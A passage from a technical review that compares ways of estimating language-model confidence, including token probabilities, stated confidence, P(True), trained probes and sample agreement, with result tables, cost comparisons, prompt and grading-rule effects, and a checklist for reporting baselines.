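Token probabilities did best on the shortest outputs, and comparing samples did best on longer ones. The tasks differed as well as the lengths, ranging from multiple-choice letters to translations, summaries and worked mathematics.

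P(True) ranked near the bottom. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that the models were too small to recognise the gaps in their knowledge. But ignorance alone would give a PRR of about 0, the same as ranking the answers at random. A PRR of −0.51 is well below that, so reversing the order of the scores would probably have worked better than chance.

P(True) did better at checking single claims in biographies that post-trained models had written. In English, its AUROC for Mistral 7B was 0.62, behind CCP at 0.74 and the product of token probabilities at 0.65. For a Chinese model, P(True) and CCP tied for the highest AUROC, at 0.61. GPT-4 labeled the claims as correct or incorrect, and its labels matched human labels on 98% of a sample in English and 89% in the other languages.

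Vashurin and colleagues also tested methods that need only a model's text output, using GPT-4o-mini and the post-trained versions of the two base models. Comparing sampled answers worked clearly better than stated confidence on TriviaQA and CoQA. Stated confidence was best on MMLU, most consistently for GPT-4o-mini.

Many of the 29 scores have no fixed scale, so their ECE can't be computed directly. Vashurin and colleagues convert these scores to confidences by fitting a rising curve to graded outputs, which keeps the order of the scores almost unchanged. Müller and colleagues based their benchmark on an earlier LM-Polygraph list but kept only methods that give a number between 0 and 1, because they wanted to measure calibration directly.

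### A trained P(IK) beside the other scores

None of these four studies included a trained P(IK). Mahaut and colleagues did, in *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024), which *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes as the closest earlier comparison of its kind. They trained a small network on a model's activations to predict, from the question alone, whether its greedy answer would be true. The alternatives were:

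- the average log probability of the question's own tokens
- the model's stated confidence that it knew the answer
- the probability of "Yes" when they asked whether it knew
- agreement among ten sampled answers.

The trained network was the most reliable, but it was also the only one of these methods trained on graded answers, so part of its advantage may come from the labels. The question's token probability is a particularly weak baseline, since it mostly measures how common the wording is.

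*VideoICL* (2024) reached a different result on questions about videos. Its system uses a confidence score to decide whether to accept an answer or try again with new examples in the prompt. Token probability worked best, a trained probe did almost as well, and stated confidence did worst. The paper suggests that the probe depended too much on its training data, which is consistent with how poorly P(IK) predictors transfer to new tasks.

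### The results side by side

Each row below compares scores within one study. Figures from different rows aren't comparable, because the questions, models and metrics differ.

| Study | Models and questions | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Qwen3 32B without reasoning mode, MMLU-Pro | ECE: agreement 0.082, token 0.149, hedging 0.218, stated 0.228 | AUROC: agreement 0.817, hedging 0.705, stated 0.689, token 0.688 |
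| Tao and colleagues | GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | ECE: token 0.074, hedging 0.166, stated 0.176 | AUROC: hedging 0.748, stated 0.748, token 0.684 |
| Müller and colleagues | 12 post-trained models, science and mathematics | Agreement best; P(True) and most stated confidence poor | Agreement rises with correctness; P(True) has no meaningful relation to it |
| Ni and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Natural Questions | Not measured | Alignment: token 0.674, stated 0.525 |
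| Vashurin and colleagues | Two base models, outputs of 7–24 characters | Measured only after fitting to graded outputs | PRR: sample similarity 0.74, geometric mean 0.71, product 0.67, semantic entropy 0.66, P(True) −0.51 |
| Vashurin and colleagues | Mistral 7B, claims in English biographies | Not measured | AUROC: CCP 0.74, product 0.65, P(True) 0.62 |

P(True) did poorly in both benchmarks that tested it. Model size can't fully explain this, because Müller and colleagues included a model with 120 billion parameters. Kadavath and colleagues got their good results from a large base model with graded examples in the prompt, so post-training and the lack of such examples are plausible causes, though neither benchmark isolates their effects.

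Agreement between samples did well in tests by Tao and colleagues and by Müller and colleagues, but Vashurin and colleagues found that comparing samples was much worse than reading token probabilities on MMLU. This is probably because their models answered MMLU with little more than a letter. Repeated samples of such short answers give only a rough estimate of the letter probabilities, which the researcher can read directly, whereas each sample is a new attempt at the problem when the model reasons first.

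The studies conflict most over token probabilities and stated confidence. Ni and colleagues favour token probabilities, Vashurin and colleagues favour stated confidence on MMLU, and for GPT-4.1 the better method depends on the metric. Michael and colleagues found little difference for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The studies take token probabilities from different text. Ni and colleagues use a short factual answer, Müller and colleagues use a letter, and Tao and colleagues use a whole explanation. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, the paper that introduced CalibSFT, uses the tokens of the stated confidence itself. A paper that reports "token probability" as a baseline therefore has to specify which tokens it used.

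Results also vary with the type of question. Tao and colleagues found that hedging had a higher AUROC in subjects such as mathematics and physics than in law and history. Müller and colleagues found that letter probabilities had a higher ECE on questions that need more reasoning. These findings can both be true because AUROC measures discrimination and ECE measures calibration.

### What each method costs

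The table counts calls per question, including the call that produces the answer.

| Score | Calls to the answering model | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | 1 | None |
| Stated confidence in the same reply | 1 | None |
| Stated confidence in a second turn | 2 | None |
| Hedging | 1 | One call to a judge |
| P(True) | 2 | None |
| P(True) with five samples in the prompt | 6 | None |
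| Agreement among ten samples | 10 | Often one to group free-text answers |
| Agreement of one answer with ten more | 11 | The same |
| Trained P(IK) | One pass over the question, plus 1 for an answer | None |

Some calls take much more computation than others. A P(True) call processes the answer but generates only about one token, while each new sample generates a whole response. Ten samples come to about 8,400 tokens at the average MMLU response length in Müller and colleagues' tests. Müller and colleagues judged the four options separately, so one MMLU question took 40 responses, or about 33,500 tokens.

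Most of the extra compute for a trained P(IK) predictor is needed at the start. Labelling 1,000 training questions takes 1,000 responses with one greedy answer each, as in Mahaut and colleagues' method, or 30,000 with Kadavath and colleagues' 30 samples each. Measuring agreement among ten samples takes nine more responses per question than giving a single answer. If every response takes the same compute, and leaving aside the training itself, the predictor uses less compute overall after about 110 questions with greedy labelling, or 3,300 with 30 samples.

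## How prompts and scoring rules change the comparison

Two careful studies can test the same model on the same questions and still disagree about whether token probabilities or stated confidence works better. One reason is that a token probability depends on all the text before the answer, and researchers use different prompts. Kim and Kang (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Asking Is Not Enough*. The figures below come from the later version of their paper, *Same Answer, Different Confidence*.

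### The same answer after different prompts

Kim and Kang tested five post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and part of MMLU, giving 20 combinations of model and question set. The models saw no answer options. A single prompt asked for both a short guess and a stated probability that it was correct. String matching then labelled each guess right or wrong.

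Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the label fixed. They placed the answer after different prompts and read the probability of its tokens each time. The bare prompt contains only the question and "Answer:". The confidence prompt, which originally produced the answer, has it follow "Guess:".

| Average over 20 settings | Bare prompt | Confidence prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Token score | 0.149 | 0.732 |
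| AUROC of the token score | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence therefore ranks answers better than a token score from the bare prompt, but worse than one from the confidence prompt.

With the bare prompt, the two methods' ECEs differed by 0.304 on average. Switching to the confidence prompt changed this gap by an average of 0.287, nearly as large as the gap itself. The AUROC gap averaged 0.145 with the bare prompt and changed by an average of 0.189. On each metric, the switch changed which method was better in 8 of the 20 settings.

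The token scores were mostly too low after the bare prompt and too high after the confidence prompt. This difference in scale could explain all of the change in ECE, but it can't explain the change in AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. For example, a right answer might score 0.10 and a wrong one 0.20 after the bare prompt, but 0.90 and 0.60 after the confidence prompt. No correction that preserves order could turn the first pair into the second. Kim and Kang also fitted a separate rising curve to the scores from each prompt, which removes differences in scale. The Brier scores still differed, at 0.196 for the bare prompt and 0.170 for the confidence prompt.

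### Why the instruction matters most

The two prompts differ in their instructions and in where and how the answer begins. To separate these effects, Kim and Kang scored the same answers after four prompts, each followed by either "Answer:" or "Guess:" at the start of the assistant's turn.

| Prompt | AUROC after "Answer:" | AUROC after "Guess:" | Average score after "Answer:" | Average score after "Guess:" |
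|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 | 0.185 | 0.229 |
| With an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.562 | 0.582 |
| Confidence prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.608 | 0.663 |
| Full confidence prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.612 | 0.732 |

The instruction to give only a short guess made the largest difference. Adding it shifted the ECE gap by 0.175 on average, compared with 0.031 for moving "Answer:" from the end of the user's turn to the start of the assistant's turn. With the instruction in place, changing "Answer:" to "Guess:" hardly affected AUROC. The exact effect of each edit depends on the order of the edits.

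A likely explanation is that a chat model given only a question often replies in a sentence. A bare name then gets a low probability even if it is right, so the token score partly measures how likely the model is to answer in a few words. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation, since both prompts asked for a letter and switching between them never changed which method had the higher AUROC.

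Greedy decoding also favours the prompt that produced the answer, because it picks tokens that are likely after that prompt. Kim and Kang repeated the test with answers that the models gave to the short-guess instruction. The token score had an AUROC of 0.775 after that instruction, 0.730 after the confidence prompt and 0.573 after the bare prompt. Someone using the score to decide whether to show a model's own answer should therefore compute it after the prompt that produced the answer.

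The effect was at least as large in bigger models. For three Qwen2.5 models with 14 to 72 billion parameters and a Ministral model with 14 billion, the ECE gap changed by 0.306 to 0.359 and the AUROC gap by 0.202 to 0.295. In base models, both gaps changed by only about 0.14, and the token score's AUROC rose in just 9 of 20 settings. This would fit if chat-style replies cause the problem, but the evidence is weak because base models often ignored the requested format. Kim and Kang could use only 12% of the replies from Ministral's base model and 16% of those from Llama's. They did not test closed models or let models reason before answering.

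Kim and Kang also reviewed 12 published studies, which used 15 methods to get a score from probabilities or repeated samples. The studies fully specify the prompt for 11 of these methods. Five of those prompts ask for confidence and six don't. The 12 studies aren't a representative sample, so the review can't show how common each practice is. Ni and colleagues found that token probability beat stated confidence. They read token probability after the prompt that had produced the answer, which is where Kim and Kang's results suggest it does best.

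### Rating supplied answers

Stated confidence also depends on the wording of the answer. Kim and Kang put other answers after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability. On TriviaQA, the model gave the main form of the right answer 0.114 more confidence than the first accepted alternative listed. The main form matched the model's own correct answers in 77% of cases and the alternative in 18%, so familiar wording may explain the difference.

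Across the four question sets, the main form of the right answer got only 0.056 more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer. On TriviaQA, when an alternative form of the right answer replaced the main form, the wrong answer got 0.019 more confidence than the right one. Confidence was lower for answers taken from unrelated questions, averaging 0.183. Stated confidence therefore reflects whether an answer looks plausible and familiar, and only weakly whether it is right.

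A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found larger effects for stated confidence than for P(True). On MMLU, placing an option in the assistant's turn instead of the user's raised confidence by an average of 0.181 when stated as a percentage and 0.268 when expressed in phrases. The confidences in a question's four options should add up to 100%, but their sum averaged 198% to 315% in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% in the user's turn, depending on the method.

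### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten confidence methods on 11 models and four sets of factual questions. They propose three criteria:

- **Robustness:** confidence should stay the same when the task is worded differently but the answer keeps its meaning.
- **Stability:** sampled answers with the same meaning should get the same confidence.
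- **Sensitivity:** answers with different meanings should get different confidences.

To measure robustness, they had each model answer under ten wordings of the task, such as "Answer the question with minimal words". They kept the wordings whose answers meant the same as the answer to the first one, and calculated

robustness = 1 − average standard deviation of confidence across wordings

Stability uses the same formula for the largest group of equivalent answers among ten samples. Sensitivity compares that group with the smallest group:

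sensitivity = average of |D_between − D_within|

D_between is the average absolute difference in confidence between answers from the two groups, and D_within is the average difference among answers in the largest group. None of these measures needs correctness labels.

These are averages over the models and question sets:

| Score | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
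| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| The same after Platt scaling | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| P(True) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| P(IK), using a probe on the question | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Probe on the finished answer | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Stated confidence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.63 |

The other four methods were a text classifier, two statistics of the model's internal states and an adjusted token probability. They all scored at least 0.97 on robustness and stability but at most 0.07 on sensitivity.

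The standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5, so robustness can't fall below 0.5 and looks better than it is. P(True) reached that minimum on a question asking which electrode is the site of oxidation. Qwen2.5 14B correctly answered "the anode" under all ten wordings, but P(True) was 1.00 for five of them and 0.00 for the other five.

A score that never changes has perfect robustness and stability, which helps explain the high values for stated confidence. P(IK) has a sensitivity of 0 because it depends only on the question.

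Low sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean poor discrimination. Platt scaling compressed the token probabilities, which cut their sensitivity from 0.18 to 0.04 but left their AUROC unchanged. Sensitivity also ignores direction, so giving the wrong answer more confidence counts as much as giving it less. Xia and colleagues also ran a more informative test, which compared sensitivity when the two groups of answers were both right or both wrong with sensitivity when only one was right. P(True)'s sensitivity rose from 0.231 in the first case to 0.347 in the second, while token probability's rose only from 0.183 to 0.200.

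The robustness of token probability need not conflict with Kim and Kang's results, because all ten wordings ask for a short answer and so leave out the change that mattered most in Kim and Kang's experiment. Xia and colleagues also excluded wordings that changed the answer's meaning, removing 12% to 36% of them, depending on the question set. A model may be more likely to change its answer when it is unsure, so the questions on which confidence varies most may be underrepresented.

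Rewording the request for confidence had a larger effect than rewording the task. The robustness of stated confidence was 0.913 across seven versions of the request, which used different scales, words and lists of phrases, compared with 0.986 when only the task was reworded. The effect varies between models. *I-CALM* (2026) found on PopQA, a set of factual questions, that the calibration of GPT-4o mini's stated confidence barely changed with the wording of the prompt or the response scale.

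### How the grading rule can choose the winner

Kim and Kang usually counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it. Excluding TruthfulQA, where almost no answers matched exactly, switching to exact match lowered accuracy from 49.3% to 38.7%. The switch changed the ECE gap between the two methods by 0.181 with the bare prompt, but by only 0.005 with the confidence prompt.

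As a simplified example, suppose every answer has a stated confidence of 0.85 and a token score of 0.15 after the bare prompt, and a stricter scoring rule lowers accuracy from 50% to 40%. The ECE of stated confidence rises from 0.35 to 0.45, while that of the token score falls from 0.35 to 0.25. The two measures were tied, but the token score now has a much lower ECE, although neither score has changed. If the token score were 0.73, as it might be after the confidence prompt, its ECE would rise from 0.23 to 0.33, and the gap between the two ECEs would stay at 0.12.

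A researcher can also make a favoured method look better by trying several grading rules and choosing the one that suits it. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) gave each of 14 methods the grading rule that favoured it most and counted how often the method ranked in the top three. They compared this with a ranking based on several model judges. Choosing the rule this way raised the share of tests in which the geometric mean of token probabilities ranked in the top three from 12.5% to 44.4%, and the share for P(True) from 25% to 37.5%. Even the share for answer length, used as a confidence score, rose from 31.2% to 56.2%.

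Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing AUROC separately with each judge's labels and averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation of the estimate, but averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

### A checklist for baselines

Anyone running a confidence baseline, or judging a paper that reports one, should check the following:

- **Answer scored.** The score and the label should refer to the same answer, and the paper should say who supplied it. Scoring the reference answer instead of the model's leaks the answer key into the confidence score. In Kim and Kang's tests, this raised the token score's AUROC from 0.568 to 0.617 with the bare prompt, an advantage that no deployed system would have.
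- **Text before the answer.** The paper should give the full prompt, including the chat template and any words that introduce the answer. Otherwise, a reader may blame token probabilities for a low AUROC that comes from a prompt that doesn't ask for a short answer.
- **Token aggregation.** The paper should say which tokens the score covers and how it combines them, so that readers don't mistake the effect of a long answer for doubt. Changing the aggregation moved Kim and Kang's AUROC gap by 0.070 with the bare prompt.
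- **Label rule.** Choosing the rule before comparing methods, and checking some labels by hand, guards against a winner that depends on grading errors.
- **Metric.** Reporting AUROC as well as ECE keeps a change in average confidence from passing for better judgment. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), where models judge whether one variable directly causes another, step-by-step reasoning lowered the ECE of a Gemma 4 model's stated confidence on three datasets without consistently improving AUROC. The bins matter too, but other ways of estimating calibration error moved Kim and Kang's gap by at most 0.027 on average.
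- **Fitting data.** The labelled answers used for temperature or Platt scaling should come from the same prompt as the test answers, not just from similar questions. When Kim and Kang fitted Platt scaling with the confidence prompt and applied it to scores from the bare prompt, the Brier score was 0.128 worse than with a correction fitted to the bare prompt.
- **Intervals.** A bootstrap interval for the difference between two methods on the same answers helps avoid declaring a winner by chance. Kim and Kang counted a change of winner only if the intervals excluded a tie with both prompts. Without this requirement, they would have counted 13 changes under AUROC instead of 8.
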